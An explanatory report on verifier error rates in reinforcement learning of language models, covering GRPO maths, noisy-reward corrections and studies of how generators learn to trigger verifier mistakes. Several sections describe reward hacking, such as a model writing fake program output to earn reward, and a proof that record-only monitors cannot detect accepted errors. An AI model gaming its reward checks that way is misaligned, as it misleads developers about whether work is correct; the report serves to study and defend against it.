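# Verifiers trained by adversarial self-play whose error rates were never measured

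## The training loop, the two error rates, and why the training record does not reveal them

In machine learning, a verifier is a model or program that accepts or rejects the outputs of another model, the generator. These outputs may be solutions to mathematics problems, computer code, images or emails. A training algorithm turns the verifier's verdicts into rewards, which are numbers that make the generator more or less likely to produce similar outputs. Developers use verifiers because a generator needs feedback on far more outputs than people could read. Some verifiers stay fixed during training, while others learn from the generator's latest outputs as the generator learns from their verdicts. Adversarial self-play is training of the second kind in which the generator earns reward when the verifier accepts its outputs, and the verifier earns reward for telling good outputs from bad.

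Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use this arrangement, with one network producing images and another, the discriminator, learning to separate them from real photographs. For language models, the usual setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check, such as an answer key or unit tests, supplies the reward. These checks can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and describes string-matching checkers that reject correct answers in an unexpected format, unit tests that pass incorrect programs, and language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Almost every error rate in the survey was measured on a fixed set of outputs, but a model's outputs change during training, and the verifier's errors change with them.

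### One round of the loop

*RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trains a generator and a verifier in turns. The generator samples a group of solutions to a mathematics problem. The verifier reads each solution and labels every step "Correct" or "Incorrect", then gives a verdict on the whole. The algorithm converts each step label into +1/K or −1/K, where K is the number of steps, so that length alone does not raise a solution's reward. It then compares rewards within the group and updates the generator to make the higher-reward solutions more likely. After a set number of these updates, the algorithm trains the verifier on fresh solutions from the current generator, rewarding it whenever its overall verdict matches the answer key, and then returns to training the generator.

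A wrong verdict affects training through the comparison within the group. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the generator samples eight solutions and the verifier accepts two, giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.7, even if it is wrong, and each rejected one gets about −0.6. As Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. In *RL Tango*, the generator also receives a reward based on the answer key, which reduces the problem, but in a purely adversarial loop its only reward comes from the verifier's verdict.

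Training the verifier can also fail. *RL Tango* reports that most of the generator's solutions were incorrect early in training, and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. Its verdicts were mostly right but useless as a reward, which shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier's quality. The fix was to give the rarer class of solutions more weight when updating the verifier.

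### The two error rates

Two rates describe a verifier better than accuracy does. For example, a verifier might judge 1,000 outputs, 200 correct and 800 wrong, and accept 196 of the correct ones and 504 of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct outputs it accepts, is 196/200, or 0.98. Its false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct outputs it rejects, is the remaining 0.02. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs it accepts, is 504/800, or 0.63. The base rate, written c below, is the share of all outputs that are correct, which is 0.2. Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR, or 0.35. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and its sign largely determines whether the generator learns in the right direction. The collapsed verifier in *RL Tango* had a TPR and an FPR of 0, so its J was 0,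 however high its accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which in the example is 196/700, or 0.28. Its complement, 0.72, is easily confused with the FPR, and papers differ in which of the two they report. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the probability that an accepted response is wrong and describes a substantial "false-positive fraction". That probability depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. If 800 of the 1,000 outputs had been correct and both error rates had been the same, the wrong share of accepted outputs would have been about 14% instead of 72%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers on generated cases, divides falsely accepted outputs by all wrong outputs, which gives the FPR. Where a test set contains no correct outputs, it reports the FNR as not applicable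 instead of as zero.

Computer security uses "positive" in the opposite sense. A malware detector's positive is an attack, so a harmful file that it misses is a false negative in that field but a false positive in this report. For detectors, the terms "missed attack" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion.

Both rates are averages over some population of outputs, so they can hide the errors that matter most. An error is random if, among outputs that are equally right or wrong, it is equally likely whatever the output contains. It is systematic if it depends on a property of the output, such as a phrase or a format. A generator can learn to trigger systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws this contrast for code. A test suite that omits a case will pass the same wrong program on every attempt, whereas random errors would average out. Two verifiers with an FPR of 0.05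 may therefore affect training very differently. The population is also whatever the generator currently produces, so an FPR measured on last week's outputs may not hold for this week's.

### Where the verifier's labels come from

Whether anyone can compute these rates during training depends on what tells the verifier that it was right.

With an answer key, both error rates can be computed without collecting more labels. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and to score solutions to them, and it reuses the reward from the solving phase as the correct score in the scoring phase. Each verdict therefore has a label, and counting the disagreements in each direction gives the FPR and the FNR. These rates are relative to the key and the program that applies it, both of which can be wrong. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that an answer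 checker rejected were correct. The key also may not cover the verdicts that determine the reward. In *RL Tango*, the key labels the final verdict, but the generator's reward from the verifier comes from the step verdicts, which had no labels in the main training runs. Even for the final verdict, the training curve shows an F1 score, normally the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which is not enough to determine the FPR.

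GAN-style loops label each item by origin, as real or generated, so the verifier's error rates at telling the two apart can be computed without further labelling. These rates do not measure how well it judges correctness, because a generated output may be correct. If every real item counts as correct, the situation matches positive-unlabelled learning, in which some items are known positives and the rest could be either positive or negative. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) sets out what such data can support. The TPR is the share of known positives that the classifier accepts. The FPR and the precision also require the base rate of positives among the unlabelled items, which a generator's developer does not have. Applying the TPR to the loop also assumes that the verifier accepts the generator's correct outputs as often as it accepts real items,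 which is doubtful when it has been trained to tell real items from generated ones.

Majority voting needs no outside labels. The generator answers a question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, studied this method on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using problems whose answers they knew but withheld from training. The vote picked the right answer on only about 70% of questions, yet at first about 95% of individual rewards were right. When the vote is wrong but the answers are scattered, most of the other answers are also wrong and correctly receive no reward. Because training rewards agreement, the answers then converge, and more outputs match the wrong label on questions where the vote is wrong. Reward accuracy fell to about 80%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found that the labels collapsed late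 in training under plain voting. Pan and colleagues add a learned verifier, which trains on the most frequent answer as "correct" and the least frequent as "incorrect", and report that reward accuracy then stays above 90%. But they could measure reward accuracy only because they had the answers. A developer who uses voting because they have no answer key can compute how often the verifier agrees with the vote, but agreement rises just as readily when both are wrong.

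In the remaining case, the model's own judgement supplies the labels. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one shared model as generator and verifier, and trains the verifier partly on the generator's recent outputs, labelled by aggregating several of the model's own verdicts. An update can raise the generator's reward just by making the verifier return "yes" more often on the model's own outputs. *Soft-SVeRL* counters this with a penalty on the "yes" rate and a fixed store of examples with known labels. Both error rates can be measured on the stored examples, but on the outputs that determine the reward, the self-assigned labels measure only consistency.

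### One equation with three unknowns

What a developer without outside labels does have is a log, and the most conspicuous number in it is the acceptance rate. Accepted outputs are either correct ones the verifier rightly passes or wrong ones it wrongly passes, so

acceptance rate = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR.

The log gives the left side of the equation, and a larger log only makes that value more precise. The right side has three unknowns. Each row below describes a possible verifier and generator for which the verifier accepts 70% of outputs.

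| Share correct (c) | TPR | FPR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.43 |

The top row is a perfect verifier with a fairly good generator. The third row is the verifier from the earlier example, with only one output in five correct. In the bottom row, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones. Knowing one of the unknowns is not enough to find the others. If a sample of known positives fixed the TPR at 0.98, for example, the FPR could still be anywhere from 0 (if 71% of outputs are correct) to 0.70 (if none are).

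The trend in acceptance also does not show whether, or by how much, correctness improved, because J was not measured. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier as a noisy channel that flips the true reward with two fixed probabilities, the FPR and the FNR. The expected reward for an output is then FPR + J × (true reward), and averaging over outputs gives the equation above in another form. While the two rates stay fixed, the change in correctness equals the change in acceptance divided by J. A ten-point rise in acceptance would mean a gain of almost 29 points in correctness if J were 0.35, whereas it would mean a loss if J were negative. This calculation also assumes that the error rates do not vary with the content of the output, an assumption Cai and colleagues expect real deployments to violate.

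A second verifier can supply more equations but requires more assumptions. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the Hui-Walter method to machine-learning classifiers, running two classifiers on two populations with different base rates. This leaves six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates), and the patterns of joint acceptance and rejection provide six equations, provided that the classifiers err independently of each other and equally often in both populations. In a test on census data split by sex, where the classifiers predicted high income, the 95% intervals missed the true values of all four error rates, although the base-rate estimates were close. On another dataset, the intervals covered the error rates but missed both base rates. Language-model judges are also unlikely to err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine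 leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a statistical model to repeated verdicts from one LLM to infer, without labels, which responses are correct. The method needs J to be positive. Across 42 settings, it separated right from wrong responses poorly whenever J was below about 0.2, and it tended to rank wrong responses above right ones when J was zero or negative. The estimate is therefore trustworthy only if the verifier is already decent, and checking that requires a small labelled sample.

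### The same record, several histories

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that a richer log would not, in general, reveal the error rates any better than the acceptance rate alone. Their record contains every prompt, response and verdict, along with the generator's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each moment. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, so the only unknown is which accepted responses are wrong. An assignment of "correct" and "wrong" to all possible responses is compatible with the verifier if it marks every rejected response as wrong.

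The proof compares two compatible assignments, one under which every accepted response is correct and one under which some are not. The same training is run under each, with the same random choices. Both runs start from the same generator, draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The fixed verifier then returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. By induction, the two records agree at every step, so a monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often whether or not there are accepted errors. Even given that errors exist, the monitor cannot reliably identify them from the record. For any assignment, there is another that swaps the correct and wrong labels among the accepted responses, and a monitor that labels a given response correctly under one mislabels it under the other.

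The swap also shows that the record alone cannot reliably guide training. If an update makes accepted errors rarer under one assignment, it makes correct responses rarer under the swapped one. Moya and colleagues conclude that no rule using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct responses. Their conclusion also applies to the common penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

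In one example, a small neural network chooses among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. At the start, the verifier accepts two thirds of the network's responses. Under one assignment of which responses are correct, all the accepted ones are, so correctness starts at 67% and rises with acceptance. Under a second, 30% of accepted responses are wrong, and correctness starts at about 47%, rises for a while and then declines. A third swaps correct and wrong among the accepted responses, and correctness starts at 20% and rises. The same training record, averaged over ten random seeds, is compatible with all three curves.

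In one language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits according to a rule and write out a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Since this verifier has no false negatives, these figures imply that its FPR rose from about 0.56 to 0.99, although its rule never changed. The researchers designed the experiment to produce this failure by planting the hint and first fine-tuning the model on a mixture that included copying it. The result shows that a training log can look healthy while correctness collapses, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

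Moya and colleagues exclude self-play, where the verifier changes, from their analysis. However, their induction requires only that no step of the procedure depend on which outputs are truly correct. A verifier that retrains on majority votes or on its own verdicts meets this condition, because its new labels are computed from the record, so the proof should extend to it. The proof does not extend to a loop with an answer key or a store of correctly labelled examples, because these supply information about correctness. The theorem also does not imply that every monitor fails on every task, since someone who knows what the task requires can rule out many assignments by reading a few outputs.

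A small amount of that kind of outside information can be enough. In the same digit task, Moya and colleagues revealed the true label of each accepted response with probability one quarter, and used those labels to train the model against accepted errors. Each run used 72 labels on average, and correctness ended at 95.2%.

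## How verifier errors change what the generator learns

The effect of wrong verdicts is easiest to work out in Cai and colleagues' noisy-channel model, where the verifier makes random errors at fixed rates. Although idealised, the model explains how a generator can learn from a reward that is often wrong.

### What subtracting the average does

A correct output has an expected reward of TPR, and a wrong one has an expected reward of FPR. With r as the true reward, 1 or 0, both cases fit the earlier formula:

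expected reward = FPR + J × r.

Every output, right or wrong, receives the FPR term as a bonus. If a share c of the group is correct, the group's expected average is FPR + J × c. GRPO subtracts this average, which cancels the bonus and leaves a correct output with J × (1 − c) and a wrong one with −J × c. A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J but do not change its direction as long as J is positive.

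Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers to a question, of which 200 are correct, and the verifier has an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2. It rewards 160 correct answers and 240 wrong ones. Most of the reward goes to wrong answers, but J is 0.5 and the generator still learns in the right direction on average. Subtracting the average reward of 0.4 gives each accepted answer +0.6 and each rejected one −0.4. The correct answers together get 160 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.4 = +80. The wrong ones get 240 × 0.6 − 560 × 0.4 = −80, because the penalties on the 560 rejected answers outweigh the rewards on the 240 accepted ones. In general, J is positive exactly when correct outputs make up a larger share of the accepted outputs than of all outputs, which here is 40% compared with 20%.

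GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.49 in the example, compared with 0.40 for a perfect verifier. The gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is therefore about 1.02, or 41% of the 2.5 that a perfect verifier would give.

### How the share of wrong outputs changes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this calculation from one update to a whole training run. In the simplest version, the generator gives either a correct or a wrong solution to a prompt, and p is the probability of a wrong one. Under GRPO, p changes at the rate

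dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the gap in advantage calculated above. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because the expected update and its effect on the probability both shrink as either kind of solution becomes rare. Learning is therefore slow on prompts that the generator almost always or almost never solves. If it never produces a correct solution, p stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

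All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- When J is above zero, the share of wrong outputs falls towards 0.
- When J is zero, the equation predicts no change, although chance differences between small groups still make the generator drift.
- When J is below zero, the share of wrong outputs rises towards 1.

A version of the equation that allows for many kinds of correct and wrong solutions multiplies the right-hand side by another positive factor, so the three regimes stay the same. Rad and colleagues conclude that, if J is positive, random errors affect how fast the generator learns but not the final result. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. In adversarial self-play, the error rates change during training, so the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

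To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some at random to produce the chosen error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
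|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The claim about the final result has weaker support, because the runs with a J of 0.3 were still far below the clean run when training stopped. The equation does not explain why a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability while a J of 0.3 added only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

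The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J does not fully explain the effect of even random errors. Rad and colleagues relate the difference to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts faster convergence when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they measured. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, explains the difference better. At the model's initial accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, and the verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%. Rewards vary much less in the first case, so J/σ is about 2.3 times as large. The real advantage would be smaller with groups of eight, because most groups would contain no accepted output and so provide no training signal.

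The common KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving too far from a reference model, also changes the conclusion about final accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that the reward and the penalty then balance at some intermediate share of wrong outputs. When J is positive, this share is below the reference model's but above zero, and it depends on J, so more training cannot make up for a noisy verifier.

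Other experiments with random errors had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

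Researchers also disagree about results at a J of zero. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its score on the same benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for Qwen's gain: a side effect of GRPO's limit on the size of updates, benchmark problems in the model's original training data, and the strength of the model. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that J is positive.

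### Errors that the generator can learn to trigger

The equation for p treats all wrong outputs alike, which is wrong when errors are systematic. Suppose that the 240 accepted wrong answers among the 1,000 all contain a phrase that no other answer contains, and that the verifier accepts every answer with that phrase. The FPR is still 0.3 and J is still 0.5, so the first update still favours correct answers over wrong ones as a class. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer gets 0.8 on average, so the generator gains most by using the phrase. As more of its wrong answers contain the phrase, the FPR rises, and J becomes negative once the FPR passes 0.8.

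Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of three to six decimal numbers, for which a program can always determine the right answer. They altered that program to make specific errors and trained several models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which solved 20.6% of test problems before training.

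| Verifier's error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, FPR 0.5 | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers at random, FNR 0.5 | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

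Random errors did this model little harm, although OLMo3-7B fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also did little harm, because a generator can learn to avoid whatever causes a rejection. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the generator cannot learn that subject from it.

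Systematic false positives did far more harm, and the two trigger words led to different outcomes. With "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all earned the same reward, so subtracting the average reward left almost nothing to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the model learned to write a program and invent its output without running it. Each reward for the word also reinforced this habit, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

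To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger, computed using the true verdicts. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the generator's other outputs. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

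| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread along with it and produce a plateau. A phrase that accompanies mistakes disappears if it is rare, because the generator finds correct answers before it finds the phrase. If the phrase is common, the generator can collapse. In the last run, it ended up repeating the prompt's instructions, which contain the phrase, and gave no answer.

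That verifier would have looked good before training. It accepted every correct answer and only the roughly 15% of wrong answers that contained the phrase, so its J was about 0.85. Rad and colleagues' generator improved with a J of 0.3. Egashira and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared numerical tolerances. When the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, accuracy plateaued. Removing one side of that range lowered the initial FPR but made the outcome worse, probably because the reward then pushed all the model's errors in one direction.

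Making the trigger unreliable greatly reduced the harm. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50%, these answers received an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The generator did not exploit the word, and training was close to normal. The harm also depends on the generator's starting habits. The same faulty verifier did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training.

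These triggers were artificial, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to accept standard opening phrases. After training, 94% of the generator's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

Systematic false positives do not always lead to a plateau or a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied the errors of a real test suite for short Python tasks. Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. In one set of runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from an extended suite with about 105 tests per task. The model, tasks and other settings were the same.

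The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extended tests, but models trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks (upper 95% confidence bound: 0.75 points). For two other small models, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point limit that the study had set in advance. The extra reward was therefore almost entirely measurement error, at least over this length of training.

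An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones found that about 48% were truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extended tests or time limits, so rewarding them did not mean rewarding wrong code. Some damage may also not show up in the average. On held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the models trained on those tests did 1.6 points worse, but this result was exploratory and did not clearly replicate in the other two models.

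The generator had a chance to exploit the leaks. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow. The task with the most truly wrong programs had 55, all different, which suggests the model had not settled on one trick. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the same wrong outputs. The study concludes that the tests were rewarding existing mistakes and that the model was not learning new ones.

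Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason why these leaks stayed harmless while "python" did not. The word "python" earned a reward on every prompt, whereas a gap in one task's tests lets a wrong program earn a reward only on that task. Because a generator uses the same parameters for all prompts, rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others too. When the verifier rejects that answer on another prompt, the answer earns less than the average reward, and the update makes it less likely on all prompts. Whether the generator learns to give the wrong answer depends on which effect is stronger.

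They tested this idea with 64 multiplication problems and a transformer small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, without changing the false positive rate. They then measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was 12.8% before training.

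When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, accuracy averaged 84.0% and the share ended at 16.0% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% between runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer came to make up most of the accepted outputs, while the separate ones still became rarer. As a control, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the transformer, so that no parameters were shared. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

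Their analysis gives an approximate condition for when a wrong answer spreads. The generator gives the answer some total probability across all prompts, and a share of that total falls on prompts where the verifier accepts the answer. The answer tends to spread if this share is larger than the overall acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate usually rises during training, an answer can spread at first and decline later. The condition covers only one of several effects of similar size, so it cannot predict the final result.

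When repairing a verifier, it matters which errors are removed. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, and so would have looked equally good by error count. One removed the wrong answer that all the problems shared, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. The first led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate.

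Applying this explanation to the leaky tests is still a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely their false positives are shared. It also fits only partly, because wrong answers confined to one problem became rarer in the multiplication experiment, while the false positives from the leaky tests mostly held steady. Steady shares fit a simpler account that Li and colleagues use as a baseline. In that account, training with a KL penalty and ideal optimisation raises the probability of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so the mix of right and wrong answers among them stays as it was in the reference model.

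Gupta and Joshi similarly find in their survey that whether the generator can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the verifier makes it. The error rate mostly affects how much harm a given kind of error does. However, their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Correcting the reward when the rates are known

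If the errors are random and someone has measured the rates, a developer can correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The backward correction solves the expected-reward formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

The denominator is J. In the example with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2, an accepted answer now gets 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards. Individual rewards are still noisy, and the noise increases as J shrinks. If J were 0.1, the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection would be 10 points apart.

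The forward correction needs only the FNR. It replaces the reward with a weight on each update:

weight = FNR for an accepted output, and FNR − 1 for a rejected one.

In the example, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, or −J, for wrong ones. The generator therefore learns by making wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to correct ones. On average, this update points in the same direction as one based on true rewards and is J times as large.

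Both correction formulas only shift and stretch the observed reward, and GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or stretch. A correction applied before that step would have no effect, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of GRPO's normalised advantages. It is unclear how much the method adds, since uncorrected GRPO already updates the generator in the right direction under random noise. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

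Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule-based answer checker, and the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. They estimated the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. The estimate depends on the small model's verdicts and assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a strict answer checker but not for a verifier whose generator is trained to fool it.

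Errors in the estimated rates affect the backward and forward corrections differently. With a true FPR of 0.1 and a true FNR of 0.2, the backward correction worked less well when Cai and colleagues gave it rates that were too high, because its denominator became too small. The forward correction changed little when they varied the FNR between 0.1 and 0.3.

Another experiment tested verifier errors that were not random. The false positive rate was 0.2 for every answer format, but the false negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, so J (1 minus both error rates) was positive for every format. Training without a correction still lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Both corrections can therefore work despite some systematic false negatives.

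There is less reason to expect the forward and backward corrections to work against systematic false positives. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on false positives that a generator can exploit. They also cite Zhu and Kang, who built wrong answer keys from a model's own mistakes and found that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The phrase example suggests why the backward correction would also fail. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2, every wrong answer containing the phrase would get a corrected reward of 1.4, while correct answers would still average 1.

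## How the false positive rate rises as the generator optimises

Both corrections and the equation for the share of wrong outputs treat the error rates as constants. But the FPR is an average over the generator's current wrong outputs, so it can rise a lot during training even if the verifier doesn't change.

### An average over changing outputs

Suppose a generator produces 800 wrong outputs, 100 with a subtle mistake and 700 with a careless one. The verifier accepts 90% of the subtle ones and 20% of the careless ones, or 90 + 140 = 230 in all, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.29. The generator then trains on the accepted outputs and learns to make each kind of mistake in proportion to its share of them. Subtle mistakes now make up 90/230, or 39%, of its wrong outputs, up from 12.5%. The verifier still accepts the same percentage of each kind, but its FPR rises to 0.47, then to 0.72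 after another round and 0.85 after a third.

More generally, let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong output. The FPR is the mean of a over the generator's wrong outputs, and one round of this filtering gives

new FPR = FPR + Var(a) / FPR,

where Var(a) is the variance of a. With random errors, a is the same for every wrong output, so the variance is zero and the FPR does not move. If a varies, the FPR rises until the generator makes only the mistakes that the verifier accepts most readily. Real training is less tidy, since a generator can also stop making a mistake altogether or find new ones. But when Egashira and colleagues trained models against verifiers that tolerated small numerical errors, the FPR over all wrong answers did approach 1, although the tolerance never changed.

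The FPR can rise without increasing the share of outputs that are accepted errors. That share is (1 − c) × FPR, where c is the fraction of outputs that are correct. A generator that stops making easily detected mistakes lowers 1 − c but raises the FPR, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. In that case training has worked, but the FPR measured beforehand is out of date.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, concludes that agreement rates overstate a verifier's value for training when they are measured on outputs that nobody has optimised against it.

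### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Accepted errors can pile up without any training. The simplest case is to sample answers until the verifier accepts one. The chance that this answer is correct is the verifier's precision,

precision = c × TPR / (c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR).

Each attempt is a new draw from the same generator, so further attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something but leave the precision unchanged. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of obtaining a correct answer within N attempts:

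chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N),

where A is the acceptance rate. Take the earlier verifier that accepted 70% of outputs with a precision of 0.28, when one output in five was correct. One attempt succeeds 19.6% of the time and three attempts 27.2%, and no number of attempts gets past 28%. Yet a batch of 20 answers contains at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. The generator can solve the problem, but the verifier cannot pick out the solution.

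Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per task from models of different strengths, and used the original tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier and a much larger test suite as ground truth. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. Extra attempts can even do harm if wrong programs are penalised, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With such a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

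Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so their result looks like the opposite of one of Iyengar's. On three code benchmarks, Iyengar found that the usual false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, was higher for stronger generators. Both results can be true because a stronger generator writes fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong even though its wrong programs pass more often.

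Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of any accepted one. In these systems the number of attempts does affect precision, because the highest score tends to rise with the size of the batch. Iyengar proves that as the batch grows, accuracy approaches the precision among the highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower than the average precision. Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result that measurements on small batches cannot predict this limit.

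### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes
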